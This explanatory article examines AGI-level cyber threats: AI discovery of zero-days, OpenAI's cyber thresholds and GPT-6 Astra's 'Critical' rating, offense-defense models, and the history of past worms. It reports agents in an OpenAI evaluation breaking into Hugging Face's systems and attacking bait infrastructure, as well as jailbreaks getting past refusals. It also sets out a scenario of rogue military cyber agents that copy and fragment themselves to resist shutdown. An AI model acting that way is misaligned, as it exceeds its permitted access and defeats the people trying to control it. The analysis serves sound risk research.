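# AGI-level cyber threats: autonomous discovery of software flaws and unsupervised coordination of global attacks

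## What the scenario claims and where it came from

An AGI-level cyber threat is one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems that find unknown flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, and run those attacks against many targets around the world without human direction. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Philosophers and computer scientists wrote about such systems long before anyone could build even part of one. Starting in 2023, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models wrote thresholds for dangerous capabilities into their safety policies. On 1 September 2026 one of them, OpenAI, announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for hacking.

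People who argue about the scenario often have different parts of it in mind. It contains at least six claims:

1. An AI system can find flaws in software that nobody knew about.
2. It can turn such flaws into working means of attack.
3. It can carry an intrusion from first access to its objective, such as copying a database or stopping a factory.
4. It can do this against many targets at once.
5. AI systems can coordinate these operations among themselves, with no people dividing up the work.
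6. The attacks cause damage on a global scale.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A real flaw may be useless to an attacker because another protection blocks its use. A tool that breaks into a web browser gives the attacker access to one computer, but the records he wants may be on another that a security team monitors. An operation that succeeds against one company may depend on peculiarities of its network, in which case attacking a thousand companies would take nearly a thousand times the effort. A thousand simultaneous attacks may still have human managers. And a well-coordinated campaign may do little lasting harm if the victims have good backups.

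The later claims do not strictly depend on the earlier ones either. Criminals get into networks with stolen passwords or through flaws that have been public for years, and an AI system could do the same on a large scale without discovering any new flaws.

### The terms, with one example

Suppose ten thousand dental surgeries run the same appointment program, and anyone who types a certain kind of text into the patient-name box gets back the records of every other patient. This programming mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. A short script that sends the text and saves the records is an *exploit*, code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

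Until the company that makes the program learns of the mistake, no fix exists, and the vulnerability is called a *zero-day* because the company has had zero days to repair it. When the company finds out, it issues a correction, or *patch*. The flaw is then an *n-day*, which is public and repairable but remains open at every surgery that has not installed the patch.

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person acting at each step. In the example, it would enter one surgery through the name box and send itself on to the next. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) describes two well-known cases. The Morris worm of 1988 used two novel flaws to spread to an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet at the time, and left their files untouched. Twenty years later, Conficker used a Windows flaw that already had a fix, but nearly a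 third of the affected systems were still exposed. So a worm can reach a large part of the world's computers without destroying anything, and it doesn't need a zero-day to spread that far.

A conventional worm follows instructions that its author wrote beforehand, so it fails at the next surgery if that surgery runs an appointment program the author did not prepare for. An *AI agent* is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. If an agent seeking one surgery's records tried the name box and found that the surgery had installed the patch, it could start looking for another way in. Security specialists call a target *hardened* when its owners have closed the usual ways in and added further layers of protection. A current web browser is hardened and the surgery is not,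 and much of the argument about AI hacking depends on this difference.

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition concerns performance on tasks and does not require a system to pursue goals of its own. The report attributes much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. Language models drafted the report, and researchers checked and revised it.

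A narrower standard is more useful for cyberattacks. An AGI-level attacker is one that can match skilled humans at nearly all the cognitive tasks an operation needs: finding the flaw, writing the exploit, deceiving staff, avoiding detection, judging which data are worth taking, and changing the plan when something breaks. A system can be very good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

### Who wants the attack

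The six claims do not specify whether anybody asked for the attack. In the version known as misuse, a criminal group or a government chooses the victims and directs the AI to attack them. In the other version, an AI agent takes an unsanctioned action, one that nobody requested and that goes beyond the limits its operators set. It may break into a neighbouring system because that is the quickest way to finish a permitted task. In the more extreme form, it pursues an aim that its developers never intended.

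OpenAI plans its safeguards around the same division. *Path to Astra* (2026), its announcement of 1 September, describes one set of protections against malicious users and another against the model itself "taking unauthorized, misaligned actions" (a model is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its developers intended). The danger from the model itself exists during internal training and testing, before any customer has access. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* again separated malicious actors from AI systems that act beyond their intended boundaries.

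The two versions of the scenario require different evidence. Assessing misuse requires knowing what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it attack, who can get access to it, and how well its refusals hold up against trickery. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model out of refusing, Astra turned down 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got past the refusals, and an attacker can try many times. Filters outside the model may also block a usable answer, so the figure measures only one layer of protection.

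None of this shows whether a model would attack without being asked. To find out, testers have to create a situation in which an attack would be useful to the model. OpenAI built such a test after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added security infrastructure around the test as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra is the stronger hacker of the two, which is a good reason not to infer from a model's hacking ability whether it will attack without being asked.

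OpenAI acknowledges that the result has limits. On 9 September it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### From a philosopher's list to a risk category

The two versions also have different origins. The best-known early account of the unsanctioned version is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He listed hacking as one of six "superpowers" that a machine far more intelligent than humans might have. It could use security flaws to escape from the computer that confined it, take over computing power elsewhere, steal money, and seize control of infrastructure. Bostrom was reasoning about a hypothetical machine, without test results, and its hacking ability follows largely from his assumption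 that it would outdo people at whatever it tried.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues from universities, civil society groups and OpenAI, shifted attention to people misusing AI that need not be superintelligent. Brundage and his colleagues argued that attackers had always faced a trade-off between the number of victims and the care they could take with each, and that automation would reduce it. For example, someone who must research each victim by hand to write a convincing fraudulent email can deceive only a few people, but software that does the research removes that limit. This version of the scenario is less dramatic than Bostrom's and needs far weaker assumptions.

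Later surveys of catastrophic risk kept both strands. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, covered cyberwarfare under military competition between states and treated AI systems that escape control as a separate category. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, published the same year by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, listed offensive cyber skills among the capabilities developers should test for, and proposed separate tests of whether a model is inclined to use such capabilities for harm. Such tests would, at least in principle, let companies measure the risk and set rules based on the results.

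### The company thresholds

By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, had published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The companies differ a good deal in defining the point at which that risk becomes unacceptable, since identifying a risk does not oblige them to define one.

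The most explicit levels of cyber capability are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is also a rough yardstick for "damage on a global scale". A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent.

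| Level | Condition: either one is enough | Risk that OpenAI attaches to it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating them end to end against "reasonably hardened targets"; **or** by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Far more attacks of the existing kinds, which may upset the balance between attack and defence | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
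| Critical | With tools, and with no person stepping in, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems"; **or** it can devise and execute novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets from "only a high level desired goal" | Catastrophe caused by a single actor who hacks military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

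The line between the levels is less sharp than the table suggests. OpenAI's plainer description of High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds close to Critical. Critical differs mostly in its breadth (many critical systems, flaws of every severity) and in the absence of a human. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected that the High level requires automation, when a model might enormously strengthen human hackers well before it could replace them. This is a strong objection, because under the misuse version of the scenario, a team of ten with the output of a thousand is already a serious problem.

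In the framework, OpenAI also treats fully unsupervised attacks as a less settled subject than hacking skill. It placed "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions such as a cyberattack without human direction, among its research categories, which are areas that do not yet meet its criteria for formal thresholds. OpenAI did recognize that a model with both High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the monitoring and isolation it uses to keep track of every other risk.

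The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), which the company has since revised, had separate cyber levels for autonomy and assistance. The autonomy level applied to a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. This was a much lower threshold than OpenAI's Critical level, because the targets were weakly defended. The assistance level concerned only misuse, and applied to a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

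Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no equivalent level. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four capability thresholds: production of known types of chemical and biological weapons, production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. The threshold for misaligned systems overlaps with the unsanctioned version of the cyber scenario, because it concerns AI that could commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe. None of the four covers a person using Claude to attack a power grid. The companies' official ratings therefore can't be used to compare their models, and a Claude model without a Critical label may be as capable at hacking as an OpenAI model that has one.

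### What "Critical" means for Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical. Its public summary said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing it at every stage.

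That summary matches the zero-day condition almost point by point. It does not match the other condition, which concerns devising and executing whole attacks from a high-level goal. Either condition is enough for the label, so the label does not imply that Astra meets both. The published evidence also fits the zero-day condition, since it consists of tests of finding flaws and building exploits, including a chain of exploits that took over a computer through a hardened browser. The designation therefore covers two of the six claims, the discovery of unknown flaws and the construction of exploits. OpenAI did not say it had shown that Astra can carry intrusions through to their objective. Simultaneous attacks on many targets, coordination between AI systems and actual damage are outside the zero-day condition. The word "many" in that condition refers to the systems in which a model can find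 flaws, and a model could work through them one at a time.

Even the narrower claim rests partly on judgement. The detailed examples in OpenAI's announcement are one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to many critical systems. Irregular, an outside tester, reached a more reserved conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It reported that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets and could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two assessments used different tests, and "hardened" has no fixed measure, so both may be accurate. Together they support the view that Astra is dangerous to much of the software in use more firmly than the view that no software is safe from it.

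The label describes what the model can do under favourable conditions, not what an ordinary customer can do with it. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to build exploits with the level of access it gives approved defenders, and the default version is more restricted. The label does not mean that Astra is AGI or that anyone has used it to attack a real target.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until adequate safeguards were specified. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. OpenAI itself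 decides whether it has met the rule. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model was rated Critical, as Astra had been, while its predecessor was rated High. The definitions may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before the designation, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect what future models can do and the environments in which they operate.

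## Arguments that automation favours attackers, and the replies

The case that automation will favour attackers begins with a shortage of skilled labour. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off Brundage and his colleagues described, between the number of victims and the care taken with each, persists because few people can build sophisticated exploits. The shortage protects places like the dental surgeries described earlier, even if their appointment program is full of flaws, because anyone able to find those flaws has better uses for a month's work. States face a similar limit, according to an article on AI agents in Just Security, a law and policy forum, because their cyber operations often depend on how many skilled operators they have.

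Copies of a model remove that limit, because a criminal with one working agent can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing. The copies needn't be very good. In an invented example, a human team costs $5,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. The agent is 500 times less reliable, but its cost per success is $5,000, compared with $10,000 for the team. If a typical victim pays $8,000, only the agent makes money. Zhuo and colleagues expect this to expose small and badly maintained software that attackers used to ignore. They also expect agents to read through each victim's files and work out what would hurt most to lose.

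One objection is that attackers may be slow to adopt agents, since an intrusion takes stealth and discipline and an unreliable tool may give the intruder away. The reply is that criminals adopted ready-made kits for fraudulent emails while the kits were still unreliable, because they were cheap. That precedent is good for criminals who can fail and try again, but weaker for an intelligence service that may get only one chance at a guarded network.

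*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the traditional view that attackers have an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must protect everything they own. The report lists the rising cost of running the most capable models among the reasons AI may widen this advantage. An attacker can spend an entire computing budget on one promising program, while a hospital would have to spread its budget over hundreds.

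Even after a defender finds a flaw and the software's maker writes a patch, the patch may take a long time to reach the machines that need it. In critical infrastructure the delay sometimes lasts years or decades, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Some systems can't stop running long enough for an update, some depend on old software to work with other equipment, and some run software whose maker no longer exists. The Chrome browser, by contrast, updates often. A RAND cost study of cyber weapons found that minor updates come out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. These figures don't include the time owners take to install each release.

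Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that defenders have long relied on attackers being slow enough to leave time for patching after a flaw becomes public, and unable to use a flaw whose details the discoverer withholds. They think neither assumption still holds, partly because an agent might search for flaws during an intrusion, whereas human attackers would have done that research months in advance. They add that agents do not need to surpass the best human hackers, because an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough, and they expect agents to gain an advantage in all four.

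### Can defenders find the flaws first?

The obvious reply is that software makers can run the same agents on their own code. They have the source code, can start before release, and can fix what the agents find. Schneier and his co-authors themselves describe a future in which companies continuously find and fix flaws as they write software, and customers use their own agents to patch the programs they buy without waiting for the maker. They call all this speculation, and they point out that a customer who patches someone else's program may break it and may be liable for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes no side, noting that tools for detecting flaws help both attackers and defenders and can shift the balance between them unpredictably.

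A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the supply of zero-days when both sides search harder. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If the two sides search independently, the attacker should expect to hold this many flaws that the defender does not know about:

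S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them at random and equally hard. If each finds 100, the attacker expects to have 90 zero-days, since the defender will have found only about a tenth of the same flaws. The attacker expects 250 if each finds 500, 90 if each finds 900, and none once both have found everything. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and hurt the attacker after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It arises because the two sides rarely find the same flaws at first, but the number of flaws is finite, so their finds overlap more as each side finds more.

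Who benefits when AI finds more flaws therefore depends on how far along the curve a particular piece of software is. A browser that professionals have scrutinised for years may be much further along than a surgery's appointment program.

The model also assumes that the defender invests in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag in security, objects that a good outcome at high levels of investment is irrelevant to a company that invests nothing. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add while the search goes on. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the long run favours defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

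The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently errs in the other direction. If both use highly optimised tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. In the extreme case, a defender with the same model and computing budget as the attacker would find exactly the same flaws, so none of the attacker's discoveries would be secret.

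The best data on overlap, or how often different parties find the same flaws, predate the present generation of AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined records of more than 200 exploits that one private group of developers had collected between 2002 and 2016. Others found and disclosed 5.76% of the same flaws in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, the overlap was 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

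These numbers weaken the case for scanning first. If flaws are so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, attackers will still have plenty to use after defenders repair the ones they find. But Ablon and Bogart note that low overlap could also mean that such flaws are few and very hard to find. Private exploit developers may also look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report flaws publicly. The 2002–2016 data cannot show whether two companies running similar models on the same program would find the same flaws.

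### An illustration with patch delay

An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities combine. A product has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has found 20 of them. The defenders search independently, and the maker issues a fix for every flaw they find.

If the defenders have found half of the 1,000 flaws, about 10 of the attacker's 20 stay secret, and if they have found 95%, about one does. If they had found only the share that others discovered in a typical year in Ablon and Bogart's data, the attacker would still have about 19. The study's survival estimates imply faster losses, with a quarter of his stock gone after a year and a half, leaving about 15. Defenders would have to search very differently from the way those records describe to reach 95%.

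The one flaw left when defenders find 95% is an average, and the actual number varies by chance. The attacker has nearly two chances in three of holding at least one secret flaw. To bring that down to about one in ten, the defenders would have to find 99.5% of all flaws. This reflects the old asymmetry that defenders must find every flaw while an attacker needs only one, although one may not be enough to get through a system with several layers of protection.

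Now suppose some machines lack the fixes. All 20 flaws still work on those machines, including the ones everybody knows about. The table gives the average number of flaws the attacker can use per machine.

| Machines that have not installed the fixes | Defenders have found 50% of flaws | Defenders have found 95% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 13 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 18 | 16.2 |

The numbers come from the formula 20 × (1 − d × i), where d is the share of flaws that defenders have found and i is the share of machines that have installed the fixes. Because the two shares are multiplied, a low value of either limits the benefit of raising the other. With instant installation, raising discovery from 50% to 95% removes nine-tenths of what the attacker could use. When 80% of machines are behind on their updates, the same improvement removes only a tenth. For software that is updated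 this slowly, the result depends mainly on the assumption about installation, and giving defenders a better model for finding flaws would help very little.

The choice of victim also matters. An attacker who needs to get into one particular well-maintained machine (the first row) depends entirely on discovering a flaw. But if any machine will do, the attacker can target the 80% that are behind on updates, and may even benefit when defenders publish a fix, because the fix reveals the flaw. The argument that AI favours attackers is therefore stronger for opportunistic crime and neglected infrastructure than for software that updates itself.

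A single judgement about all of cyberspace would hide these differences. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people mean by the balance, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and what each side spends. It suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim either way is to move it towards defence.

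### Military agents that escape control

The argument so far supports expecting more attacks of familiar kinds. The best-developed argument for a catastrophe is by Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. The two researchers, at the Australian National University, describe a state that builds an agent to plan and carry out cyber operations alone, then loses control of it. They complain that writers on AI safety have usually assumed a superintelligence and been vague about how it would do large-scale damage. Their own scenario doesn't require a superintelligence. A central program receives a broad order from the state and divides the work among specialised programs, such as one that researches the target and another that looks for flaws.

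To show that this is feasible, Dubber and Lazar go through the seven stages of a cyberattack defined by the arms company Lockheed Martin, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and cite an AI tool or a reported use of AI for each. They conclude that specialised tools can already complete every stage independently, or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access gained and does it. They therefore see integration as the main remaining problem.

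That may understate the difficulty. If each of seven tools worked 90% of the time and any failure ended the attack, the whole chain would succeed only 48% of the time. An agent can retry a failed step, which raises the odds, but a failed step can also alert the victim. Several of their examples are research prototypes or cases in which human attackers asked a chatbot for help, and neither shows that the stage works without people. They concede that they know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

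Dubber and Lazar's explanation of why states would want such agents doesn't depend on these technical details. States already threaten one another's infrastructure because the prospect of losing electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand", retaliating automatically after an enemy had destroyed the government or cut it off from the network. This would appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect the resulting race to push governments into fielding agents before testing them properly.

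The damage could then become global if a rogue cyber agent copied itself to other networks. A rogue armed drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent might keep running by splitting its model into parts on different machines and keeping spare copies of each part. If defenders shut down some machines, the others could rebuild the missing parts. Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders would have to find every fragment and might never be sure that they had.

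They answer three objections. One is that autonomous systems are fragile and fail in unfamiliar conditions. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow published formats, and that worms with no intelligence have spread around the world and done billions of dollars of damage. This is a good answer about moving through networks, but it is less convincing about deciding what to do once inside, because they acknowledge that success in tidy test problems does not represent the messiness of real systems.

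One objection is that copying a large model would create conspicuous traffic. They reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without timely detection, and that a careful agent would put full copies only where there was spare computing power. They also argue that inspection under an international ban would be nearly impossible, because exploits become worthless once a state reveals them, and that software spreads more easily than fissile material. These points are serious, but an agent that has to make thousands of large transfers needs nearly all of them to go unnoticed, and the examples of theft show only that some do.

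Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model whose parts exchange data over slow and unstable connections would suffer delays that limit its speed and stealth. They think a well-resourced state could solve these engineering problems within a few years. If they are wrong, a dispersed agent might be very hard to remove but too slow to do much. The defences they recommend are mostly old ones, such as dividing networks into separate segments and keeping manual controls for water and power. These limit the damage even if nobody detects the agent or finds the flaw it used.

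### What unsupervised global coordination would require

A thousand agents can attack a thousand doctors' surgeries independently, and the total damage is the sum of what they do. Agents need to coordinate when their attacks affect one another, for example when an attacker wants the power to fail in several countries on the same night so that none can help the others. The arguments that rely on agents being cheap to copy are much stronger for independent attacks than for coordinated ones.

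Scanning the Internet for exposed machines is easy, but to black out several countries, agents would need to know which substations matter, how operators would respond, and whether the systems they can reach control those substations. Much of this knowledge exists only inside the companies concerned. The agents would have to steal it before choosing targets, so the plan would depend on earlier intrusions succeeding.

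When one copy of an AI agent finds a flaw, the others can use it at once, which no group of human hackers could match. But if one copy uses the flaw clumsily and a defender notices, the software's maker can issue a fix, and every copy loses access wherever owners install it. Copies of the same model may also share the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. The copies' messages to each other also leave traces that defenders can follow.

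An attacking agent also needs computing power. If it rents computers, it needs an account and a means of payment, and the provider can cut off its access. If it steals computing power, it doesn't have to pay but must stay hidden from the owners, and if it spreads itself over many small machines, it faces the delays that Dubber and Lazar describe. The agent could fund the operation through crime, but that would attract attention before the main attack.

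Remaining undetected gets harder as the number of intrusions grows. Suppose a simultaneous attack needs 100 prepared footholds, and each has a 99% chance of staying hidden until the attack. If the chances are independent, all 100 stay hidden about 37% of the time. A planner can prepare extra footholds in case some fail, but each one gives defenders another chance to discover the campaign and warn everyone else.

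The agents would also need one consistent aim over weeks or months. Each copy sees different evidence, and some of it may be false, because defenders can plant decoys. One copy may lock a server that another is using to spy. A central commander can prevent such conflicts, but then defenders can stop the whole campaign by finding that one system. Letting the copies decide among themselves removes this weakness but makes it harder to keep them on the same plan. Dubber and Lazar combine a central planning program with a network that can repair itself, but they do not show how the planning would stay coherent when the planner exists in many places.

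In some versions of the scenario, some of these requirements are already met at the start. A state that launches the attack can supply the target intelligence, computers, money and aim, so the agents only have to carry out the attack. An agent that escapes by accident may start with some of these and must keep them. An agent that nobody built for attack would have to acquire nearly all of them, which makes this the most demanding version.

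### Is skilled labour the real bottleneck?

The argument that cheap copies of AI systems favour attackers assumes that a shortage of experts is what holds attackers back. Suppose an operation takes 100 days, of which 20 are skilled work and 80 are spent waiting for permission, gathering intelligence and gaining access. An AI system that did all the skilled work instantly would shorten the operation by only a fifth.

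There is evidence that some attackers are in this position. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complex rules on secrecy, and to assemble enough experts. Only the last is a shortage of labour. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, United States Cyber Command was too often slowed by its organisation rather than by a lack of skill or technology. TheCommand was built for patient intelligence work, the commentary says, and operations that might help within hours in a crisis take it weeks or months.

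The developers Ablon and Bogart studied needed a median of only 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the cost of a zero-day exploit to its value and short supply rather than to labour. But supply is short partly because few people can find such flaws, so this evidence supports the claim less than it seems to. If agents could find them, the price might fall even though wages were never a large part of it.

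A government frustrated by slow approvals could also choose to remove organisational limits by giving an agent authority to act alone, a temptation that worries Dubber and Lazar. This would eliminate the delay in the chain of command, but it would also remove the people who might have stopped a mistake.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of their effects, and control over those effects, so an attacker who improves one tends to lose some of the other two. The trade-off arises because attackers work through the victim's systems. As he explains in a summary for Lawfare, their access has to stay hidden at least until the effect occurs, since a victim who discovers it can cancel passwords, patch flaws and remove the malicious software. An attacker who hurries is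 more likely to be discovered or to break the wrong thing, and causing a larger effect requires getting deeper into systems that the attacker understands less well than their owners do.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he refers to five major disruptive operations by Russia and judges that the strategic value of cyber operations will be modest. Jason Healey (2022), another scholar of cyber conflict, objected that this judgement ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation is subject to the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals grow more important and urgent.

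AI could ease the trade-off without removing it. An agent that reads a company's technical manuals in an hour might learn in a day what took a human team months, and so gain speed without losing control. Other delays do not depend on reading speed. An attacker who needs a password that an engineer types once a month still has to wait for the engineer to type it. An agent also cannot rehearse the effects on a power grid without an accurate copy of the grid. Much of the theory's evidence comes from human operators, so we cannot use it to estimate how large the remaining delays would be.

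In *Deception and Detection* (2026), Maschmeyer goes further and argues that defence has more to gain from automation than offence. He says attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders need to recognise patterns, which models do very well. This argument is shakier than the trilemma. The trilemma rests on the attacker's need to stay hidden in someone else's system, which is inherent to the activity, while this argument rests on a weakness of present models that the next ones may not have. It also assumes that somebody is watching the network, so it doesn't apply to a small organisation with no monitoring.

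The trilemma also restricts some attackers much more than others. A government that wants a particular power station to fail on a particular day, without damaging its allies, needs speed, intensity and control together. A criminal gang that wants ransom from any hundred companies has no fixed date and can let most of its attempts fail. Skilled labour may well be the gang's main limit, and cheap copies of a capable agent would remove it.

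## What past worms and major cyberattacks show about global damage

Cheap copies of an AI hacker could multiply the number of attacks, but the harm also depends on how far each attack spreads and what it does to the computers it reaches. Worms are the best evidence on both points, because they run without anyone directing them and several have reached computers around the world within hours. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, covers the Morris worm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the spread of what was then the fastest worm in history. Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, estimated the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They consider these two plausibly the most costly cyberattacks ever.

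| Worm | Reach | Speed | Damage | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | Up to 6,000 computers | Hours | Estimates from $2 million to $98 million | University experts removed it from most sites within two days |
| SQL Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes | Outages in several countries, with no agreed total | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
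| WannaCry, May 2017 | About 150 countries | Seven hours before it stopped | About $1 billion | An accidental kill switch |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukraine, then companies worldwide | Hours | About $10 billion | It ran out of connected machines |

### Makers who lost control

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the 1988 worm. It copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly, much faster than he had expected, until many of them stopped responding. When he realised this, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message arrived too late. The incident took up a lot of staff time and did no permanent damage, though GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread.

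Nobody has identified who wrote Slammer. Moore and colleagues judged him a decent but unremarkable programmer who borrowed much of his code from a published exploit and made mistakes in the part that chose new victims. The worm had no instructions to steal or destroy anything, and its author had no way to recall it. Each copy sent out traffic as fast as its connection allowed, which was enough to disable cash machines, cancel flights and knock out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Washington State.

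The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 both used powerful Windows exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and both attacks followed within three months. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom, but first it tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. A researcher studying the worm registered the address and accidentally stopped it. NotPetya had no such kill switch. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, wiped their data, and spread through their internal networks. According to Halstead and Righetti, its makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm elsewhere because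 foreign companies with offices in Ukraine had networks that crossed the border.

NotPetya illustrates Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control. A military service with a definite target achieved speed and intensity but lost control of where the damage fell. A state that cared less about bystanders might not count this as a failure. Still, none of the four makers could steer their worm after releasing it, so these cases are evidence of unsupervised spread but provide little evidence about unsupervised coordination.

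Only the Morris worm relied on new flaws. Microsoft had issued a fix for the Slammer flaw months before the outbreak, and for the flaw behind both 2017 worms in March of that year, a month before the leak. The affected machines were those without the fix, as in the earlier illustration of patch delay.

### How fast a worm can spread

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics:

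da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the proportion of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and *t* is time. *K* is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour (or per second) at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The factor (1 − *a*) slows the spread later on, since more and more of the machines that the worm tries already have it. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

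a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

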